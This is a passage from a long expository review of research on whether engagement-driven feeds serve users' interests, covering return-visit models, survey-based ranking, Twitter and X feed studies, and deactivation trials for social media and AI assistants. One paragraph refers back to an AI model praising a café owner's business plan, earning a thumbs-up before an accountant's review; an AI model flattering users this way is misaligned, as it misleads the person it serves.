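Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate useful visits from impulsive ones by their timing. In their model, each visit makes further visits more likely for a while. Part of this boost comes from the pull of moreish content and fades quickly, and part comes from real usefulness and fades slowly:

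boost after time t = a × F × e^(−F×t) + b × S × e^(−S×t)

Here a is the strength of the pull, b is the usefulness of the visit, and F and S are the fast and slow rates of fading. In the simulations, F is usually 4 and S is 1. If a and b are both 0.4 and time is measured in days, each part leads to 0.4 extra visits on average, so counting visits can't distinguish them. But right after the visit, the pull adds 1.6 to the daily rate of visits and usefulness adds 0.4. A day later, the pull adds 0.03 and usefulness 0.15. After a moreish session, someone comes back within hours or not at all, whereas the effect of a useful session lasts for days.

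Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform with enough data can recover both usefulness and pull from the times of people's visits and what they saw. It can then recommend what each person found useful. In simulations where usefulness and pull were slightly opposed, recommending by both gave users about half as much utility as recommending by usefulness alone.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method only on data simulated from their own model, so the results show that it works if people behave as the model assumes. The method requires that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is hard to satisfy on a feed that keeps adapting to them. It also fails when the effects of moreish content and of usefulness fade at the same rate. The paper explicitly leaves out long-term addiction, which is the hardest case for any measure based on return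 visits. The model would count a lasting habit as usefulness because both fade slowly. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could also raise its number of daily users by serving so much moreish content that the short boosts keep bringing people back.

Ranking by predicted engagement does well on retention. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users kept on roughly chronological feeds for months or years spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In Twitter's long-running comparison, which began in 2016, users on such feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Critics who think engagement ranking harms people therefore can't expect to prove it with retention figures.

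### Quality ratings and predicted survey answers

Platforms also add non-engagement signals to their rankings. One is a quality score, which is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or simple rules, such as marking down sites that carry too many ads.

Many of the platform staff who spoke to Cunningham and colleagues had found that items with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower quality, and said the relationship was strong enough to cause real problems. It seemed to be stronger for political and health content. Choosing by signal can do harm in this situation, as in the earlier example with a correlation of −0.6, although the participants gave no common figure. Some results suggest the opposite. When researchers gave Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. But Facebook's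 normal ranking already included quality terms, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of engagement alone.

Participants generally believed that giving weight to quality increases retention in the long run, as it did in the Facebook and YouTube cases above. Similarly, when YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention later rose. In each of these cases, the company gained by giving up some short-term engagement, so we can't infer from them what a company would do about a kind of quality that helped users but made them visit less.

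Another approach is to ask a random sample of users about individual items, for instance whether a post was worth their time, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers. Even a correlation this weak can help, because a feed has many items to choose from. If predicted and real answers both follow bell curves, the top 1% of items by predicted answer would score about half a standard deviation above average in a real survey.

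Facebook has tried to account for long-term value when ranking political posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%. In another case, Facebook used people's clicks on the X that hides a post to predict what they would dislike. Answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3%, and the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts fell by 8–10%.

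Survey results depend on how the company words the question. Several participants said that most people give a 4 or 5 out of 5 whatever the question, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. Some platforms test different wordings until they find one that agrees with the quality scores they already use. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Such a question can help a company defend its ranking, but it doesn't test the ranking independently because it was chosen to agree with existing measures.

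Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, and that others did not. If a company keeps only the models that predict retention, the survey becomes another way to forecast the outcome the company wants. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests an outside check using independent surveys of whether users regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control over it. These surveys would identify many people like Tom, but not Dan.

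### Asking about users' lives

A few companies have combined a holdout with questions about how users are doing in general, which comes closer to measuring users' interests than any other method described here. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". It surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had stayed on the older ranking for six months, and found no difference in general well-being between the two groups. In another holdout test, the number of people who gave the highest rating for satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but measures of well-being did not change.

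These null results are some evidence, because a survey of 100,000 people split into equal groups would probably detect an average effect of 0.02 SD. But they come from comparing versions of a ranking, and using Facebook at all could leave a person worse off under either version. Like ordinary A/B tests, holdouts also miss effects that reach both groups, such as effects on society as a whole.

An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a change lowers well-being by a full standard deviation for 1% of users and does nothing to the rest. The average falls by 0.01 SD, which a survey of that size would probably miss, but on a platform with a billion users the change would harm ten million people. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to most viewers but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. For this reason, the Knight-Georgetown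 Institute wants platforms to measure and publish harms to at-risk groups separately. YouTube has designed a version of its recommender to reduce the unhealthy content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

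## What users say they want compared with what they respond to

Companies survey users mainly for their own purposes. Outside researchers have also asked people what they want and compared the answers with what those people choose or with what an algorithm chooses for them.

### Films for tonight and films for later

Someone choosing a film for next week is much like someone answering a survey, because neither has to watch the film now. According to the blog Decision Science News, research on this goes back to an experiment that Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman published in 1999. People chose three films, one to watch that day and two for later days, from a list that mixed light entertainment with serious films such as *Schindler's List*. In the figures usually quoted, fewer than half chose a serious film for the same day, but 63% chose one for the second viewing and 71% for the third.

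A later study found a similar pattern among paying customers, using four months of rentals from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. The same customers took longer to return documentaries and other films they felt they ought to watch than to return action films. When a customer rented two films in succession, the second had about a 12% chance of being returned first. That chance rose by about 1.3 percentage points if the first was the worthier film. INFORMS's *DVD Rental Companies Forecast How Long Customers Will Retain Movies* (2009) suggested that rental companies could use this pattern to predict when a disc would come back.

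The effect is small, and a customer may keep a documentary for two weeks because she is waiting for a free evening. The difference also shrank as customers gained experience with the service. Some were presumably learning which films they would watch, which would mean their early choices were partly bad predictions of their own behaviour.

### Tweets that users did not want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about the posts in their own feeds. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed.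 Participants rated all of these tweets, mixed in random order. They said what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Many took part more than once, giving 1,730 sets of ratings.

Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the opposing political side appeared in 44% of the algorithm's political tweets and 37% of those in the chronological feed. Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey (anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness) when they read the algorithm's choices. Milli and colleagues had expected those choices to make people happier and less angry, since a pleasant feed should bring them back.

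The algorithm did worse than the chronological feed at choosing political tweets that people wanted, by 0.18 SD. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the percentages in the preprint of the same study:

| | Algorithm's feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets that users wanted | 56% | 60% |
| Political tweets that users did not want | 22% | 16% |
| All tweets that users wanted | 65% | 63% |
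| All tweets that users did not want | 13% | 13% |

Over all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, so the algorithm must have done better on the non-political ones. Milli and colleagues do not report those separately, but we can estimate the figures. If a quarter of the tweets in each feed were political, which is close to what their other results imply, users wanted about 68% of the algorithm's non-political tweets and about 64% of those in the chronological feed. People who used Twitter for sport or video games therefore probably got a slightly better feed from the algorithm, by their own account. Users also wanted more than half of the political tweets the algorithm showed them.

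Milli and colleagues did not record what their participants clicked on. They infer a conflict between engagement and stated preference because Twitter designed its ranking to raise engagement and the company's own tests found that it increased time on the site. But Twitter may have had other aims for the ranking that month. Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared 1,387 times in the algorithm's feeds, about one tweet in twelve, and 151 times in the chronological ones. The newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had changed its code to promote him, which Musk denied. If Platformer was right, some unwanted tweets may have reached users for reasons unrelated to engagement.

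The chronological feed is also an odd baseline, because it shows more tweets from accounts that post often. Reuters, a news agency, supplied 532 tweets to it and only 14 to the algorithm's feeds. Part of the difference in anger between the feeds may come from comparing news agencies with commentators. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

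### Ranking by what users say

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, −1 if not and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores. The researchers broke ties at random in one version and in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other political side in another. The table shows how many standard deviations each feed differed from the chronological one.

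| | Twitter's algorithm | Ranked by users' answers | Ranked by answers, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |

Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted removed most of the anger that Twitter's algorithm had added and made readers happier. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with. Under Twitter's algorithm, right-leaning tweets had made up 16% of the political tweets shown to left-leaning users, compared with 8% in the chronological feed. For right-leaning users, the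 share of left-leaning tweets was 21% in both feeds.

The version that broke ties against hostility avoided much of this problem, and users rated it just as highly. A platform could therefore reduce hostility without showing users tweets they said they wanted less, at least among these tweets. It would be acting on its own view that hostility is bad, since users said they wanted the hostile and the civil tweets equally. Real feeds also have thousands of candidates instead of twenty, and the platform would have to predict most of the users' answers.

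### Values and replies on X

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values in general rather than about particular posts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale of 19 values, which include caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed. The researchers could then see which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks.

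The researchers compared people's ranking of the values with how the posts ranked them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 for the accounts people had chosen to follow and −0.15 for the algorithm's selection among those accounts' posts. The algorithm most strongly boosted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and held back posts about caring and dependability.

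Users' likes and reposts matched their values quite well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published weights had once favoured them heavily over likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a few angry replies led the algorithm to show people more of what annoyed them. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further, reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. The paper's figures don't support that for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies.

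The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The engagement records with labelled values cover 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, there were about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism by experiment, but they say it should be tested that way.

The algorithm's selection also correlated more negatively with Democrats' values (−0.23) than with Republicans' (−0.04). A preregistered replication again found a partisan difference, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. X's algorithm may therefore have worked against Democrats' values but not Republicans'. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the cause was still unclear. There may be more right-wing content on X for Democrats to argue with, or Democrats may be more willing to argue.

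The feeds date from September and October 2024. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed in response to the study that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait". He said that in July 2026 X began giving the reply prediction 15 times as much weight when a friend had written the post, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X has not released data that would let outsiders check the size of the reduction.

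A mismatch between a feed and a user's values is weaker evidence that the feed is bad than the user's answers to Milli and colleagues' question, because people don't necessarily want their feeds to reflect what they care about most. For example, a nurse who values caring for others above everything else may open X for jokes about football.

### Feeds that users can steer

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people choose which values to emphasize in their X feeds. Their software re-ranks a feed using one slider for each Schwartz value, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). Among 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with the values they had reported in a questionnaire. People seem to want feeds that reflect their values to some extent, but the questionnaire is a rough guide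 to what they would choose.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether people could notice the re-ranking. In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side and were asked which one contained more of a value they held strongly. They were right 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders and then tried to pick out the resulting feed. They succeeded in 73% of trials when they had moved one slider and about 62% when they had moved several. The researchers did not ask which feed people preferred, and each person used the system for only one session.

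*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a longer but much smaller trial, in which 15 people used YouTube Shorts for ten days. Everyone could write down what they wanted to see more or less of, such as "Beatles History". For eight of them, software called Compass also showed short questions while they watched, suggested new preferences and kept adjusting the feed. The other seven had to remember to open a separate page and start each adjustment themselves.

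Videos that people had said they wanted made up 49% of the feed in the Compass group and 20% in the other group. People in the Compass group changed the wording of their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the seven people in the other group made one change in total. One of the seven forgot that the system existed. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much unwanted material they saw.

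People in the Compass group also spent 59% of their viewing time on what they had asked for, somewhat more than its share of the feed. This seems to conflict with the idea that people ask for worthy material and then ignore it, as some Quickflix customers did with their documentaries. But many of the requests were for things like sitcom clips and restaurants, which take little willpower to watch. With 15 participants from one university, the result is only suggestive, and Barua and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was better off.

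### Reasons to doubt the answers

When asked what they want, people may give answers that make them look good. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by asking 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to assemble a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement did, and considered the result more satisfying. But people may recommend more serious reading to others than they want for themselves, so the imaginary person could make the bias worse. Kim and colleagues also left out four people whose behaviour had matched what they said they wanted, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is, though they can help explain it.

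Milli and colleagues' results suggest that the wish to look good does not fully determine what users say they want. Participants could easily have claimed to dislike all political hostility, but they still asked for attacks on the other side.

Low response rates are a bigger problem for companies than for researchers, who can pay participants. Suppose 400 of an app's 1,000 users like a new feed and 600 dislike it. If 10% of the first group and 4% of the second answer a survey, the company gets 40 favourable answers and 24 unfavourable ones, and concludes that 63% of users like the feed when the true figure is 40%. Surveying a million users at the same response rates would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be 63%. Even Milli and colleagues, who paid $10 for half an hour, got usable answers only 1,730 of the 2,504 times someone agreed to take part.

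The result of a survey comparing two feeds can depend on which question it asks. Milli and colleagues asked the same people several questions about the same tweets. Twitter's algorithm scored 0.12 SD higher than the chronological feed on whether each tweet made people happy, but it would have looked harmful if the survey had asked only about anger. When asked whether they wanted similar tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but preferred the chronological feed's tweets on politics.

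Users also have trouble judging a product as a whole. Epstein and colleagues asked people which values they thought X's algorithm promoted. The answers correlated weakly with people's own values, at 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats. The correlations between people's own values and those the algorithm was measured to promote were lower for both groups. A survey asking whether X reflected its users' values could therefore have produced a reassuring result.

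People find it even harder to judge a feed they have never used. Milli and colleagues' participants rated individual tweets from the chronological feed, but rating ten tweets is a poor substitute for using that feed for a month. They might have found it dull, or missed posts that friends wrote while they were asleep. One person in the Compass trial, whose feed was full of classic rock, doubted that electronic music production would ever appear in it. After asking for it, the person found it "a big help", a reaction that a survey beforehand could not have recorded.

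Finally, people may ask for feeds that only confirm their opinions, as the re-ranked tweets suggest. Epstein told 404 Media that the prospect of "value echo chambers" was "very scary", but guessed that many people do want to see a range of views. None of these studies examined whether an echo chamber would be bad for the person reading it, as opposed to the society they vote in. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value down, which would mean overruling some users' stated preferences to keep them exposed to other values.

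### When an answer is better than a click

People can answer survey questions without much reflection. Milli and colleagues asked at least ten questions about each of roughly twenty tweets in a half-hour survey, which leaves about nine seconds per answer, not much longer than it takes to like a post. The survey's main advantage over clicks was that users could say what they wanted to see in future. A reply to an infuriating tweet does not show whether the user wants more like it. Some users said they wanted fewer such tweets, and they could say so while still arguing with them.

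People's answers come closer to their reflective preferences when they have had some time away from the product and are judging a pattern of use. Tom, who overruns the limit he sets himself, will probably give a more considered answer if he is asked about the whole evening the next morning than if he is asked about a funny video right after watching it. His answer about whether the video was worth his time would mostly reflect whether he laughed.

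People need the relevant facts as well as time to think, as theories of informed preference emphasise. A man who believes an account's false health advice may ask for more of it even after a week of careful thought. Similarly, if the café owner were surveyed just after the assistant praised her plan, she would give it full marks for the same reason she clicked thumbs-up, and the company would have counted one reaction twice. If the company asked her again after an accountant had gone through the rent with her, her answer would reflect information she didn't have when she clicked.

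A researcher could find out how much this matters by asking people about the same posts twice, once immediately and again after a delay or with new information. In the study by Milli and colleagues, 447 participants came back at least once, but each time they rated whatever was then at the top of their feeds, so the data don't show how many would have changed their minds.

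## Experiments that remove or limit a product

A deactivation experiment shows how people fare without a product. Suppose an app's users spend an hour a day on it and would each want $100 to give it up for a month. Their choices suggest they would be worse off without it. If researchers pay a random half of them to stop using it, and that half then feels as good as the other half or better, the app does less for their mood than their choices suggested. It might still be worth having for its news or event invitations.

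People may use an app more because they are already lonely, so comparing heavy users with light ones can't replace an experiment that removes or limits the app. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons with data from their own experiment. The results differed from the experimental estimates in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

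### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and three co-authors paid American Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating cut Facebook use by 60 minutes a day and raised an index of well-being by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations (based on 1,637 people), with larger gains for people who had felt worse beforehand. People who deactivated also knew less about the news, which the index doesn't measure.

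The 2025 study is about twenty times larger. Allcott and colleagues worked with Meta before the 2020 presidential election and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They randomly chose 27% of the participants and offered them $150 each to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone deactivated their account. After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

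On a typical day, 15–20% of the people offered payment to stay off Facebook used it anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group. The payment reduced normal Facebook use by about 87%, so the researchers divided the raw difference between the groups by 0.87 to estimate the effect of staying off completely. This raised the figure from 0.052 SD to 0.060 SD.

The estimate for Instagram was 0.041 SD. If Instagram had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 1.6% of the time, which would normally count as significant. But the study tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and testing more outcomes produces more false positives. After a correction for this, the figure rises to 14%, above the 5% limit the researchers set in advance. The Facebook result is significant with or without the correction.

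The effects differed between groups of users. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, and the estimates for all other groups were less than half as large. The effect of leaving Facebook was concentrated among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences are better treated as hypotheses to test.

People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps. According to tracking software on some participants' phones, leaving Facebook cut time on its app by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with apps such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. If those apps affect mood in the same way, giving up all of them could have a larger effect.

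Several of the researchers worked at Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta also did its own deactivation research, which became public in court.

### How much phone use comes from self-control problems

A deactivation experiment doesn't show why people use a product as much as they do. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumed an impulsive self that overrides the reflective one. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much phone use comes from this kind of self-control problem. They followed 1,933 American adults with Android phones for about three months in 2020. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. More than half said they used their phones too much, and only 0.5% said too little.

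The researchers randomised two treatments separately. One was a tool for setting daily time limits on apps. Nobody was paid to use it, and a new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to set it before the temptation arose. In the last three weeks, 78% of the people with the tool still had limits that stopped them from using an app. Someone who always used her phone as much as she had planned would have no reason to set such a limit. Over twelve weeks, the tool cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

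The other treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During that time, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. As in Google's ad studies, the difference that remained measures habit.

Habit makes self-control problems worse, because an unplanned hour today leads to more use later. In the researchers' model, an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. In their first three weeks the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. If that is the direct effect of self-control problems, the long-run effect is

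24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

or 31% of the original 153 minutes.

People usually quote the 31% figure from the study, but it depends on the model more than the 16% does. If habit worked as it does in the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. On the other hand, they assume that the tool removed self-control problems entirely, which makes the estimate conservative because many users could postpone a limit when they reached it. Most of their alternative assumptions give figures above 31%.

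The bonus also lets them put a price on the problem. Since $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would cut it by 24.3 minutes, as the limits did. The first unplanned minute is almost worth having, while the last falls short by the full $1.09 an hour, so the average shortfall is half of that:

½ × (24.3 / 60) hours × $1.09 ≈ $0.22 a day

That comes to $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people were willing to give up, on average, to keep the tool for that long. So people can spend a large part of their screen time against their own plans and still lose little, because they don't much mind how they spend those minutes. Across 240 million American social media users, the loss would be about $19 billion a year. The calculation leaves out any harm or benefit that builds up over time.

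Participants also showed Tom's other weakness, a failure to foresee their own behaviour, but only to a modest degree. People without the limits or the bonus underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent use. The bonus raised well-being by 0.09 SD and the limits by 0.04 SD, though the effect of the limits could easily be due to chance. The gains came mainly from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

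### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

A product can also leave people worse off without any lapse of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. A computer set the offer at random, and a student could be picked to deactivate only if her minimum was below it. She would then be paid the computer's offer, not her minimum, so she had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

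The researchers then described a mass deactivation at the student's university, which would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. They asked how much she would need to be paid to leave if they had already asked all the other participants to leave. Finally, they asked how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants, including her, to leave together.

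| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves after the others have been asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

For the mass deactivation, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap. To see how it works, set the value of life without TikTok at zero. The average user would pay $24 to get there, so life as a TikTok user is worth −$24 to her. She wants another $55 to leave alone, so being the one person outside is worth

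−$24 − $55 = −$79

She stays because −$24 is better than −$79. More willpower or better information about the app would not change her decision, since staying is the right choice as long as everyone else stays. Her behaviour shows which of the two available options she prefers, but not whether she would prefer that everyone leave, which nobody can choose alone. A survey that asked whether her time on TikTok was worthwhile could miss the problem for the same reason.

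A company can profit from such a trap by making absence more painful, for example by making it more obvious who is missing. People then use the product more even though it has become no better for them. In an ordinary A/B test, this would look like an improvement in retention.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would also have paid for the mass deactivation. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, the most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% named as their main reason for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

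That fear doesn't explain everything in the table. If it were the only reason to stay, the payment students required should have dropped much closer to zero once the others had been asked to leave. Some of the others would have refused, and most of what people watch on TikTok comes from strangers. The researchers suggest that students may also enjoy a platform more when fewer of their peers are on it. Generosity may also have affected the answers, because the researchers promised to pay the other students whatever they required if the mass deactivation went ahead. As a check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, where missing out should matter little. Students valued those apps less when the question was about everyone losing them, but the value stayed well above zero.

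The answers for TikTok are also hard to reconcile with each other. Although 60% of its users would pay for a four-week mass deactivation, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may want a month off together but not a permanent end. For Instagram, 46% would pay and 57% would prefer a world without it, so the payment measure doesn't always give the more negative result.

Only 57% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Students estimated about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation would happen. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the low valuations.

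### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, a random 306 agreed to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. People who complied received $40 a week, which came to $80 for fourteen days and $5.71 for one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers checked for ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

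Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD in the fourteen-day group relative to the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). The study found no significant effect on emotional state or time spent working. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, but only 442 people answered that survey, so the apparent increase may be noise.

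Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant can replace contact with people as a side effect of being useful. Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, that they would otherwise have got from AI. A thumbs-up for a recipe shows that the user liked it, but not whether it replaced a phone call to a relative.

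The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to other people for help that would have been sought from AI, while 42% reported little or no change in social life. The effect was no larger for people who used AI for more minutes a day, though it was larger for those who had been using ChatGPT for longer. It is also unclear why the difference lasted. At the follow-up, the fourteen-day group said they were using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

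The trial was also small for the effects it found. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a difference of 0.3 SD, three times the one they reported, so their failure to find an effect on mood is weak evidence that there was none. The estimated improvement in mood at follow-up was 0.076 SD, which is larger than the Facebook effect but not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 442. In the one-day group, 74% finished the last survey of the main study, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group. If the most sociable members of the one-day group were the ones who dropped out, those who remained would look lonelier than they should. Adjusting for unequal dropout gave similar results, but the adjustment could use only what the researchers knew about the people who left.

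The study didn't measure how much work people finished, so those without an assistant may have worked the same hours but done less.

### What paid volunteers can show

The volunteers in these experiments are unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to one study, and fewer than 1% completed it. Everyone in it was willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week, so the people who valued it most did not take part. Some of those people presumably get a great deal from Facebook, while others may be unable to stay away, and the results don't apply to either group.

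Participants also know whether they have stopped using the product, because there is no placebo version of something like Facebook. Someone who has read that social media is bad for her may report feeling better because she expects to. Having the control group leave for a short time reduces this problem, since everyone then knows they are in a deactivation study, but people still know whether they have gone back. People who stayed off Facebook could also expect $125 more than the control group, and those who gave up AI about $74 more, which might slightly improve their mood.

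Six weeks is short compared with the years over which Dan lost his friends. A longer break could help more, as people rebuild old routines, or less, as they lose touch with friends they could reach only online. The effect on one person who leaves alone also doesn't show what would happen if everyone left. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if TikTok were banned for everyone than if only they left TikTok.

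Because deactivation removes a whole product, an average effect near zero could mean that the product does very little, or that its benefits and harms cancel out. The time limits are more informative here because people chose what to cut, and they set the tightest limits on Facebook. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing AI assistants to encourage contact between people, and don't recommend giving the assistants up.

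### Whether small effects mean little divergence

Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025) raises the question of how large the Facebook and Instagram effects are, and there is a good case that they are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD moves a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect is as if 3.8% of people had moved up one step on a five-step scale, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook does about 22% as much and leaving Instagram about 15%. Reason (2025) stressed that the Instagram effect is not significant after correction for multiple tests. A sceptic could add that people don't use Facebook only to feel happy. If they accept a slightly worse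 mood in return for news and contact with relatives, their use may match their interests quite well.

One reply is that the effect should be compared with what people's use implied, which was a benefit. People who spend the better part of an hour a day on something might be expected to miss it. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because mood responds only slightly to things of modest value. In the Facebook and Instagram sample, people earning $50,000 to $100,000 scored 0.16 SD higher on emotional state than people earning less than $50,000. Suppose that the two groups' incomes differ by $50,000 and that money explains the whole gap in mood. A product worth $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, would then be worth

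0.16 × 1,300 / 50,000 ≈ 0.004 SD

and nobody would notice its loss in a survey. What needs explaining is that mood moved the other way, by about fourteen times as much. The margin of error on the Facebook estimate runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.09 SD, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though optimism about quitting or the extra $125 could account for part of it.

Seven earlier trials of giving up social media for at least a week found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. Their results ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, and both extremes came from samples of about 150 people or fewer. The largest study found a smaller effect than this average, which gives some support to the sceptics. But it mostly compared Facebook with other apps, and its participants left while their friends stayed. A student caught in the trap Bursztyn and colleagues describe could feel no better after leaving alone and still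 be right that she and her friends would all be better off without the platform.

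## Trials that measure both approval and a later outcome

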